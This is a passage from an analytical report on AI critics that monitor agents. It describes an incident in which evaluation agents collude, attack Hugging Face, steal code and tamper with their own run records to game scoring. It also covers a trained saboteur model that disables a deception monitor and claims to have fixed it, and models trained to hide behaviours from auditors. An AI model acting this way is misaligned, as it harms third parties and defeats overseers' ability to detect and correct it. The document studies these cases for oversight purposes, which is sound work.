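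These limits apply only to the kinds of fault that were planted. A critic that catches every expired policy may still miss a refund to the wrong person. Planted faults can also be easier to spot than natural ones, as Xu and Gao found when a simple word-based classifier picked out inserted errors. If the critic's own model writes the faults, it may leave out the errors it can't recognise. Past incidents and faults devised by people or other models make a better test. The critic should also see them in the format it will meet in use, since Khullar and colleagues found a weakness that appeared when models rated their own fresh work but not when they rated fixed examples.

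An operator with two critics should record which faults each one misses. If each misses 6 of 60 faults and 3 of those are the same, the joint miss rate is 5 per cent, and the formula at the start of this section gives a correlation of $(0.05 - 0.01)/0.09 = 0.44$. This estimate is rough because there are so few misses, but it is more useful than assuming independence.

Planting faults can't reveal the kinds that nobody thought of, so people also need to read a random sample of real runs without seeing the critic's verdicts. The sample must include runs that the critic did not flag, because reading only flagged runs shows how many flags are false but not how many faults the critic missed.

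In the earlier example, the critic flagged 6,860 of 100,000 runs, 1,960 of them correctly, and left 93,140 unflagged. Suppose people read 1,000 of the unflagged runs and find no fault. By the same calculation, up to 0.3 per cent of the unflagged runs, or about 279, could still be faulty. The critic's recall is then at least $1960/(1960+279)$, or 88 per cent. Its true recall in the example is 98 per cent, but showing that would take a far larger sample, because only 40 of the 93,140 unflagged runs are faulty. At 20 minutes per run, reading even 1,000 takes more than 300 hours. Human readers also miss faults, which would make the critic's recall look higher than it is.

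The operator has to repeat these tests whenever the critic's model or the subject agent's model changes. Replacing the subject agent can lower an unchanged critic's recall, for instance because the new agent comes from the critic's model family and shares more of its errors. Suppliers sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name, so rerunning a small set of planted faults on a regular schedule is also worthwhile.

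## AI critics in real investigations and audits

In August 2026, three researchers relied on AI critics as they tried to find out why hundreds of AI agents had attacked a company. Unlike a test with a planted fault, their investigation had no known answer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could exploit security flaws in software. The test ran tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone on its own task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident,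 the agents got into parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of these agents had tasks they probably could not solve by the permitted method. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's internal tests, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own runs, though the investigators found only small-scale cases, in about 7 per cent of the traces.

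The published accounts differ on why the agents chose Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions, and *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes the attack the same way. The difference affects the remedy, because better protection for the solutions would do little to stop agents that are trying to learn how they are scored.

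### Three people and 1,300 traces

Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and received about 1,300 traces, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each trace had only one million tokens, together they would contain nearly a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

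The investigators therefore used critics running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. OpenAI provided the model use for free, and the investigators estimate its value at roughly $400,000, or about $300 per trace, although that total also covers work on the messages. The critics that Barke and colleagues tested cost 5 to 18 cents per run diagnosed, but they read much shorter traces and answered one fixed question.

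Much of the work consisted of twelve sweeps through all the traces, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. A sweep worked as follows:

1. A critic read every trace in sections and listed the entries that showed the behaviour.
2. It explained each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. Another critic read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, went back to some of the traces, and wrote a report.
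4. The investigators read the report and checked selected passages themselves.

The bottleneck was the last step, in which investigators read and used the critics' analysis. The critics produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. When critics write faster than people can read, unread reports pile up instead of unread traces. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

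### What the critics got wrong

Some of the errors were factual. One critic missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure for an early draft, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. A third searched the traces for anything interesting, and many of its claims did not hold up when the investigators checked them, though it did find some real conflicts between agents.

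Errors of judgement were harder to catch. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The critic that wrote up the case never clearly said that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then asked a second critic to review the case. It suggested that the first may have been too harsh, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board and, as far as it knew, perhaps from the code's owner too. Approval from fellow attackers does not excuse the agent's conduct, but a reader who saw only the two reports might have concluded that the truth lay somewhere between them.

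Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose trace it was reading. A second critic running on the same model was likely to do the same, so it was a poor check. About one in twenty of the agents under investigation also ran on the same model as the critics.

The sweeps also missed cases. A first sweep for deception did not detect the tampering with records, which the investigators found only in follow-up work. A sweep designed to find tampering then flagged 96 traces but missed several others, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. The figure of 7 per cent is therefore a minimum. The sweep for agents that deleted messages also found a communication channel that the sweep for such channels had overlooked.

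The results also depended on how strictly a critic read its instructions, so the figures are of little use without their definitions. One sweep found that at least 20 per cent of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their records. Earlier estimates were around 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria and counted some other ways of interfering with the scoring.

### Results that the investigators could check

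The investigators could check some of the critics' work against a known answer. At first they had only about 285 traces, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they wanted to know how much was missing. They drew 100 messages at random and had a critic look for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the critic found the agent for only three of them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six.

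The critic had missed about half of the authors it could have found. Its conclusion was still right, because even six out of fifteen meant that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 traces, which overlapped with the first set. When the investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages, a critic traced 93 to the exact action and linked another six to an agent. With one author missing out of 100, the true share of missing authors could be as high as about 5 per cent.

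The investigators also needed to know when each action had happened, which the traces did not record. The critics helped write a program that estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To test it, the investigators hid times they already knew and had the program estimate them. In about 139,000 cases, half of the estimates were within 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8 per cent within five minutes. However, parts of the traces with many known times were overrepresented in the test, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off.

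The investigators had no comparable test for whether an agent had been deceptive. They had to either read the passage with enough of its context or trust the critic, and they often lacked the time to read.

### How far the investigators trusted the result

Wijk and colleagues say that their AI critics probably made further errors that nobody caught. They add that the critics chose and summarised most of the anecdotes, so the critics' biases influenced what the investigators believed. This may have made the agents seem better-intentioned than they were, or cleverer and better organised.

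The third limit is that the critics may have been deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, knowing it was outside its task. Reading hundreds of traces about agents helping each other might also have made a critic more inclined to protect them. The investigators noticed no critic lying, but they are not confident they would have detected it.

Better instructions reduced some of these problems during the investigation, but the investigators still believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written more useful reports. In its frontier risk report of May 2026, which Wijk and colleagues cite, METR had similarly judged that AI agents showed significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts.

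They also say that a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. This is consistent with their criticism, since a human expert's better judgement is of little use on traces the expert never reads. People could instead have done a smaller investigation by closely reading a random sample of traces. This could have described typical behaviour more reliably, but it could not have followed a message from the agent that wrote it to the hundreds of agents that acted on it.

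The findings about the number of agents involved and the order of events therefore deserve more trust, because they rest largely on searches and counts that others can repeat. Findings about the agents' motives depend more on the critics' interpretation. For example, the investigators saw many attempts to trick the automated scorer but only weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people at OpenAI. That finding is reassuring, but an overly charitable critic would also produce it. OpenAI also reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

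### Warnings before the attack

Weeks earlier, around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI had observed an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access, according to the company's technical report.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual scanning of OpenAI's internal research network. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a shared software service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI's account of that day gives no reason for the advice.

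The agents continued until their activity made the service unavailable late on 4 July. Another alert the next day led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaws the agents had used, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The repair did not make the impossible tasks solvable, and on 8 July agents set up a new message board. They first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

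OpenAI staff spotted the activity in both May and June, although Jackson and Ford write that the company missed several chances to do so. The information did not reach the people who could have acted on it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know in early July about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It made the connection on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

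OpenAI says that its current monitoring, in which critics examine agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident in detail, and it did not give a false-alarm rate. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

Even if the claim is right, an earlier alert would not have been enough by itself. Staff received the 27 June alert two weeks before the breach and understood much of what was happening, but the run would continue unless somebody found a reason to stop it. A new response rule may therefore matter more than the new critics. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert about it and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

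The new rule also makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one could now halt a sound experiment. Most flags for rare behaviour can be false. Several stages of checking could filter out some false flags. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: probes of the model's activations, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

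The outside investigation cannot explain why the run continued in June. Its seven questions concerned the models, their instructions and the agents' behaviour, and the agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the decisions people made.

### An audit of known saboteurs

Nobody knows how much the critics missed in the Hugging Face case, because nobody has a complete list of what the agents did. In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers knew which models were saboteurs because they had trained them. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of a Claude model, three trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two harmless ones for comparison. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a program that monitors AI models for signs of deception, because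 it kept crashing. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs, so that it could no longer detect anything, and said the problem was fixed.

In the first stage of the audit, an automated auditor called Petri tested the models in many invented situations, scored the resulting conversations, and wrote a summary for each model. Then Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He was not told which were which, and he classified all five correctly. A random guess would have been right one time in ten if he knew there were three saboteurs, and one time in 32 if he did not.

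Petri's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, the model whose training had included the most blatant sabotage. Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour. He put the probability that a model was working against Anthropic above 97 per cent for the saboteurs and below 50 per cent for each harmless model.

Petri had almost always marked the individual conversations correctly, but the evidence got lost when it combined thousands of them. Suppose 20 of 2,000 conversations show clear sabotage and score 10, while the others average 3. The overall average is then

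$$\frac{20 \times 10 + 1980 \times 3}{2000} = 3.07$$

which looks almost the same as 3. A person who reads the 20 highest-scoring conversations sees the sabotage at once. The harmless models made this worse because they also misbehaved fairly often, in scattered and erratic ways. Compared with the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less, all three saboteurs would have stood out by their averages.

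An organisation that uses critics to look for rare but serious faults should therefore have people read the worst individual cases, regardless of the summary's conclusion. Reading them would not have helped if the critic had scored the sabotage as harmless. The saboteurs also made little effort to hide, because their training had not taught them to evade an audit. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect, and they have not seen their automated auditors investigate it effectively.

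### Auditing models that do not confess

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an automated auditor on models trained not to admit what they do. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, for a total of 56 models.

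The auditor, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged that any guess matched that behaviour. With 16 runs per model, each row of the table below covers 896 runs, except the row that gives a range.

| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
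|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Dictating the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

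The auditor's success depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool raised the success rate on the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

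Running the auditor again helps less than would be expected from these averages, because its successes are concentrated in the easy behaviours. Using chat alone, it identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. At that rate, five runs would have about a 28 per cent chance of finding the bias, and would produce 50 guesses for somebody to check.

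More evidence did not always lead to better conclusions. In two thirds of the runs where the auditor could have a model continue raw text, it never did. With Petri's summaries, it recognised models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its successes on animal welfare fell from 60 to 37 because it followed leads from the summaries and asked fewer questions of its own. The summaries also directly described one model's growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation, but the auditor mistook this for a tendency to please the user.

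Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a stronger auditor might do better. But behaviours that researchers implant through narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop by themselves. All 56 models in *AuditBench* also have a hidden behaviour, so the results measure how often an auditor finds one but not how often it raises a false alarm. An auditor that must always make ten guesses would make them even about a model without one.

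## Who answers when a critic finds a fault

An audit finding, even a correct one, does not oblige anyone to act. In the Hugging Face case, the agreed scope of the outside investigation excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. The investigators could establish much of what the agents had done, but not why staff had let the run continue in June.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor owes an explanation to the forum, which may be a court, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The forum can question and judge that explanation, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European Union institutions, but the same roles exist in a shop whose AI agents overpay a customer.

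### What a critic can supply

If the shop's owner asks why €50 left the account instead of €20, the owner is the forum and the manager who put the agents to work is the actor.

| Step | What a critic can supply | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the actor | The agent and step that led to the overpayment | A person or organisation that owes the owner an answer |
| Explaining and justifying | A record of what the agents did, and an explanation | The reason last year's policy was still in the folder |
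| Questioning | Further searches of the trace, and replays | Answers about decisions made outside the run |
| Judging | A comparison with a written rule | The choice of rule, and a verdict on people's conduct |
| Consequences | Nothing | Repayment, a new contract or a dismissal |

A critic helps most by explaining what an agent did. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues turn an agent's trace into a report for people without technical training. Their software splits the user's goal into small requirements. For each one, it records whether the agent acted as if the requirement was settled, and whether the trace contains evidence that it was. A language model proposes the entries, and fixed rules reject any that do not cite a specific place in the trace.

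In the refund run, one requirement might be that the policy is still in force. The policy agent acted as if it was, but nothing in the trace supports that, so the report would show a mismatch. Vineis and colleagues caution that a mismatch alone does not establish a failure, since the policy might have been in force. The report also cannot justify the manager's decision to leave the old file in place.

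Bovens treats possible consequences as essential to accountability, because without them an organisation is only volunteering information. They can be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot punish an agency but can expose its failings to a parliament that can pressure it. A critic could similarly help a forum by examining runs and reporting to somebody with power over the operator.

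A critic cannot answer for a fault in the operator's place, because it has no money, job or career to lose. The operator can retrain a critic or switch it off, but this only corrects the critic, and the owner can still ask the operator for an explanation. IBM made the same point about computers in general on a 1979 slide, which the Blog of the APA (2023) discusses.

Who can demand an answer depends partly on who lost out. If last year's policy had granted 5 per cent, the customer would have received €10 instead of €20 and could have complained to the shop. A court or a consumer group might also ask questions, and Bovens notes that different forums apply different standards and are likely to reach different verdicts. A court might ask whether the shop's policy was lawful, which a critic can't establish by checking payments against that policy.

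### Cause, prevention and fault

The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, distinguishes establishing facts and causes from applying standards to people's conduct. In the refund case, the two tasks lead to different answers.

The critic names step 2, and replay confirms that opening the current policy there leads to the right refund. Replay also shows that a check before the payment at step 5 would have prevented the loss. The shop had set no limit on what the agents could pay without a person's approval. A limit of €40 would have stopped this payment. At the correct rate of 10 per cent, that limit would have delayed proper refunds only on orders above €400.

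Step 2 is the decisive step, so by the usual definition the policy agent's choice there caused the loss. The cheapest way to prevent such losses may lie elsewhere. Suppose the shop finds 400 overpayments in a year, averaging €30 each. Outdated documents led to 100 of them, and wrong orders, misread dates and double payments led to the rest. With invented costs, its options might look like this:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Overpayments prevented | Cost per overpayment prevented |
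|---|---|---|---|
| Make the policy agent check the date of every document | €1,350 | 90 | €15 |
| Have staff keep the folder free of outdated documents | €1,900 | 95 | €20 |
| Compare every payment with the current policy and the order | €1,600 | 320 | €5 |
| Have a person approve refunds above €40 | €2,400 | 100 | €24 |

The best-value fix is a check just before payment, three steps after the step the critic named. A shop that followed only the critic's diagnosis would improve the policy agent but still make more than 300 overpayments a year.

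Neither answer settles who was at fault. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues explain blame, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, as causing harm through faulty action. Whether the shop or the developer acted faultily depends on what happened before the run:

| What happened before the run | Who was at fault |
|---|---|
| The developer told the shop to remove expired documents and set a payment limit, and the shop did neither | The shop |
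| The developer promised that its agents recognise expired documents, but never tested this | The developer, and perhaps the shop for setting no limit |
| Both parties took every precaution they could reasonably have been expected to take | Nobody |

The trace could be identical in all three cases, so no critic could tell them apart by rereading it. Replay does not help either, because it restores the agents' state but not what the two companies promised each other. The evidence is in contracts, test reports and e-mails. A critic could search those as well, but somebody would still have to decide what care the shop should have taken.

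### When nobody could predict the failure

Some philosophers expect AI to produce many cases in which nobody seems to be at fault. Andreas Matthias made an early version of this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine answers for what it does. But if a machine learns, neither can predict its behaviour, so neither can fairly be held responsible for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

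The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the argument that people bear less responsibility as they lose direct control.

Automated critique weakens the premise that an agent's failures can't be predicted. Nobody can say in which of tomorrow's runs the agent will open the old policy, but a critic that has read last month's runs may show that it did so in 30 per cent of them. A shop that knows this and keeps paying without a check cannot call the next overpayment unforeseeable. The argument still applies to the first failure of a new kind and to faults that the critic misses.

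Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), denies that there is a gap. In Kiener's view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not careless and could not have foreseen the particular outcome. The main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck and walk away. He owes the family an account of what he did and what care he took.

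The same reasoning applies to harm with several causes. In one of Kiener's examples, a self-driving car's software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up, while the owner has fitted tyres with less grip. Neither the software error nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but the engineer and the owner must both answer for it. Someone who contributed only a little must still answer, though a larger contribution may strengthen the obligation. Since engineers, testers, regulators and users may all contribute to an accident, Kiener concludes that AI leads to an abundance of responsible people.

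Kiener concedes that most philosophers do not recognise this form of responsibility and that the argument for it is not conclusive. The argument also does not settle who should pay or face punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Kiener's argument mainly addresses moral accountability, the duty to explain oneself to others. If the shop and the developer had both taken proper care, each would still owe an explanation, but neither would be culpable. A critic's record would make the explanation more precise and could help show that the shop and the developer had taken care.

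### Too many people involved

Responsibility can also get lost because too many people contributed. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, a group that includes Nissenbaum, describe it at four levels:

- No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a piece of software.
- Different teams build different parts, often with code from outside.
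- The finished program depends on other programs.
- The hardware may be at fault instead of the code.

This problem is worse when one company trains a model and another adapts it, because many people have worked on the model before the second company starts.

A critic can reduce the problem within a run by showing which agent passed the wrong figure to which. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through reused models as a technical challenge researchers can address. But the trace usually doesn't show the people who chose the model, wrote the agents' instructions and set no payment limit. A critic also involves more people, including its supplier, whoever set its threshold and whoever reads its flags.

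Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign responsibility, not all of which require it to establish what each person did. The forum can hold the organisation to account as a whole, or start with the person at the top, who then questions subordinates. It can treat every member as answerable for everything, which Bovens considers appropriate only in special cases, such as small bodies that decide together. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is the fairest method but requires the most investigation.

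An underpaid customer can go to the shop without knowing which agent made the mistake. Identifying which agent failed becomes important when the shop wants to recover the money from the developer or has to decide whether an employee was careless. A shop that makes the customer wait for a critic to find the faulty step is delaying an answer it already owes.

### Blaming the nearest person

Sometimes blame falls on a person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

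One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators switched off pumps meant to cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator for the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored repeated problems with clogged filters.

Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot had done so, and by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

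A critic can put a reviewer in the same position. Suppose the critic flags 6,860 of 100,000 runs, as in the earlier example, and the shop gives one employee 200 hours a year to check them. That allows 105 seconds per flag, but at 20 minutes per trace the job would take almost 2,300 hours. If the employee then clears a faulty run, the critic has done what its supplier promised, and the log records that a human approved the payment but not how little time they had to check it.

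Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The blame went to the manufacturer rather than the technicians, partly because the accidents had been investigated for months before they became widely known.

A critic could speed up such an inquiry enough to finish it before the public settles on a culprit. But if its quick diagnosis names whoever acted last, the critic can itself start the misplaced blame. In *POIROT*'s simulated clinic, a single critic usually blamed a later participant or nobody when the first agent was at fault. Elish's cases illustrate a pattern but cannot show how common it is. Before accepting a finding of human error, an organisation can guard against this pattern by asking what the operator could see and do.

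### How critics can strengthen accountability

AI critics make it cheaper to investigate agents' failures. In Barke and colleagues' study, an AI diagnosis cost a few cents. At that price, a small shop or a consumer group could examine hundreds of runs that it could never afford to have people read, provided it can get the traces. Critics can also raise an alarm in time to prevent harm.

The most important effect of agents that find faults may be to remove excuses. Nissenbaum observed that the software industry treated bugs as a natural hazard for which nobody had to answer. Cooper and colleagues point out that a new debugging tool can turn an unavoidable error into a negligent one. They also warn that machine learning offers a new excuse. If a developer says that its system for detecting skin cancer is right 94 per cent of the time, it can dismiss any particular mistake as one of the expected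 6 per cent.

A critic can test that excuse by checking whether the errors share a cause. If a quarter of the shop's overpayments come from outdated documents, those overpayments are not random errors that the shop must accept. Once the critic reports this, the manager has to fix the documents or explain why not.

This gives careless organisations a reason not to look. They can avoid learning about faults by not running a critic, or by setting its threshold so high that it rarely flags anything. They can therefore still plead ignorance unless the forum also treats a failure to check as a fault. When a run costs a few cents, an organisation would find it hard to argue that checking a sample was too expensive.

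Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, goes further and argues that software is easier to hold accountable than people, because problems in a large company's application are easier to identify than problems among scattered individuals, the public can pressure the company, and the company can reprogram the application. This is a good argument that software is easier to correct, since a repair to the refund agents applies to every later customer. But in Masley's example the company faces the pressure, so by Bovens's definition the company is accountable, not the software.

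### How critics can weaken accountability

A critic's report can also direct attention to the software and away from the people who deployed it. Many critics have to name an agent and a step, so they cannot answer "the shop set no payment limit." MAST's 14 failure modes also leave this out, because they describe what agents do wrong. A manager could quote an accurate report that the policy agent made an error and never mention the missing limit. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet, which helps cause a shooting death but has no intent.

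In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) make a similar complaint about the word "autonomous". When an organisation attributes a failure to an agent's autonomy, it seems to have identified the cause, and people stop asking who chose the agent's permissions and approved its use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on decades of research into disasters such as Chernobyl to argue for studying the whole system, including the people and organisations around the technology, not just the reliability of its components.

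People may also stop checking carefully. Elish cites research showing that pilots become less aware of their situation as automation increases, and that their skills decline when they seldom use them. A reviewer who has approved the critic's last 500 verdicts without finding a mistake is likely to read the next one less closely. Medsker and Virmani add that people often correct an AI system's errors before they cause harm, and the system gets credit for being reliable. If the shop then cuts the reviewer's hours because the agents seem to need little supervision, it loses the corrections that made them reliable.

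The greatest weakness is that the operator usually chooses the critic. The operator also decides what the critic reads, what counts as a fault, where the threshold lies and who sees the results. An honest operator may do all this well, but a forum should still treat the critic's report as part of the operator's own account. The report is more useful if the forum is also allowed to run a different critic on the same traces and read a random sample of the runs that the operator's critic passed.

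### Oversight that people can carry out

In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh argue that putting a person in charge of an agent achieves little if that person cannot supervise it. They set out four conditions for effective oversight:

- Users know what the agent can and cannot do.
- They can see what it is doing.
- They can direct and limit it.
- They can step in before a small error becomes a serious one.

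The last condition depends on the other three, because a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell when to press it. According to Passi and Singh, companies tend to provide the button and neglect the other conditions. Even with a complete log, people may struggle to see what happened. In one example, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

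Their fieldwork took place in a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly's data to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the result passed the outcome test. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked.

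This case supports the use of critics, because one that reads the trace could catch an error that the outcome test missed. It also shows that somebody has to tell the critic that the laboratory averages each fly separately, and explain why taking a shortcut matters even when the number is right.

Passi and Singh argue that live monitoring is exceptionally hard for people, but they base their account on a team that reviewed runs afterwards, so they did not measure this. One reply is that people no longer have to do the monitoring. In Canale and Soulis's tests, live critics stepped in on nearly every failing run, and most raised few false alarms.

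The reply is right about the reading, but somebody still has to supervise the critic. The same four conditions apply to that person, who must know which faults the critic tends to miss, be able to see what it read, be able to change its settings, and be able to overrule it in time. Supervising the critic may be far less work than following every agent, but the organisation must provide for it.

### Getting a finding to someone who can stop the work

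In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026), Singh applies the argument to the Hugging Face attack. The agents' activity looked like a different problem to each team. A researcher reading a trace could see odd behaviour, a security tool could register suspicious network activity, and the staff running a shared service could see it malfunction. Each view suggested a different, limited response. Singh concludes that evidence of a failure has to reach people who have the authority to intervene and can judge the work as a whole.

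Singh also warns that repairing a service can seem like enough reason to continue. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this pattern in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Engineers and managers repeatedly judged technical problems manageable, and each decision to proceed made the next problem easier to accept. Singh therefore wants OpenAI's safety team to review findings from research and security staff before work resumes. The team should be able to demand wider changes or refuse a restart, and the company should record its evidence and reasons.

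However, authority alone would not have been enough, since the staff who handled the June alert advised against stopping the run. Singh's demand for recorded reasons addresses this better than a new reporting line would, because it makes continuing the run a decision that somebody has to defend.

If every flag halted a run, most halts could interrupt sound work, and staff would soon look for ways around the rule. This is a strong objection to halting on every flag but a much weaker one to Singh's proposal, which concerns decisions to resume after a serious incident. Those decisions are rare enough for people to examine closely.

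A safety team inside the company also answers to the company's managers, who can overrule it or change its role. Singh accepts that the company's judgements need outside scrutiny too, but outsiders may also depend on the company. METR has acknowledged that it made some drafting and redaction judgements partly out of concern about whether developers would invite future investigations, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. Singh therefore argues that evaluators need enough time to verify evidence, permission to examine the company's decisions, and access that the company cannot withdraw when it dislikes the results.

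### What each party should do

Passi and Singh set out duties for companies that build agents and companies that deploy them, but none for the supplier of a critic. Under Kiener's two conditions, that supplier can also be answerable for a failure. It has a duty to guard against certain faults because it sells protection against them, and its critic's approval can be one of the causes of a failure, as when a shop pays out money because the critic approved the payment.

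| Party | Before the agents start work | After a critic reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Let users trace each result to the steps behind it; provide usable limits and explain them; disclose known weaknesses | Find out whether other customers' agents have the same fault, and warn them |
| Deployer | Set permissions and payment limits; secure access to logs and the right to an independent review; name someone who can stop the agents, and give them time and training | Stop the work or record why it continues; explain the failure to those it harmed |
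| Supplier of the critic | Publish miss and false-alarm rates for each kind of fault; disclose which model the critic uses; allow independent tests | Keep a record of what the critic read and concluded; announce changes to its model; correct wrong findings |

The duties for developers and deployers largely follow Passi and Singh, while those for suppliers are based on the measurements of critics. For example, a deployer needs to know a critic's false-alarm rate to interpret its flags, and which model it runs on to judge the risk of shared errors.

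No supplier can promise that its critic will catch every fault, but the supplier must be accurate about what the critic misses, so that the deployer can decide whether to add a payment limit or a second check. If the supplier reported its figures honestly and the shop still removed its only human reviewer, the shop has to answer for that decision. If the supplier claimed that the critic caught 98 per cent of outdated policies without ever measuring this, the shop has good reason to demand an answer from the supplier.

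The division is less useful when one company has all three roles. OpenAI developed the models that attacked Hugging Face, ran the test, and monitors its own agents. One of its models also did most of the reading for the outside investigation. In the refund case, the shop, the developer and the critic's supplier each have a financial reason to question the other two. Nobody inside a single company has that reason, so the questions have to come from a forum the company does not control.

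## What the law requires and what an AI finding proves

Courts and regulators are forums that a company does not control, and they can demand records and impose penalties. Most of the rules that deal with failures of AI agents had not taken effect by 5 December 2026:

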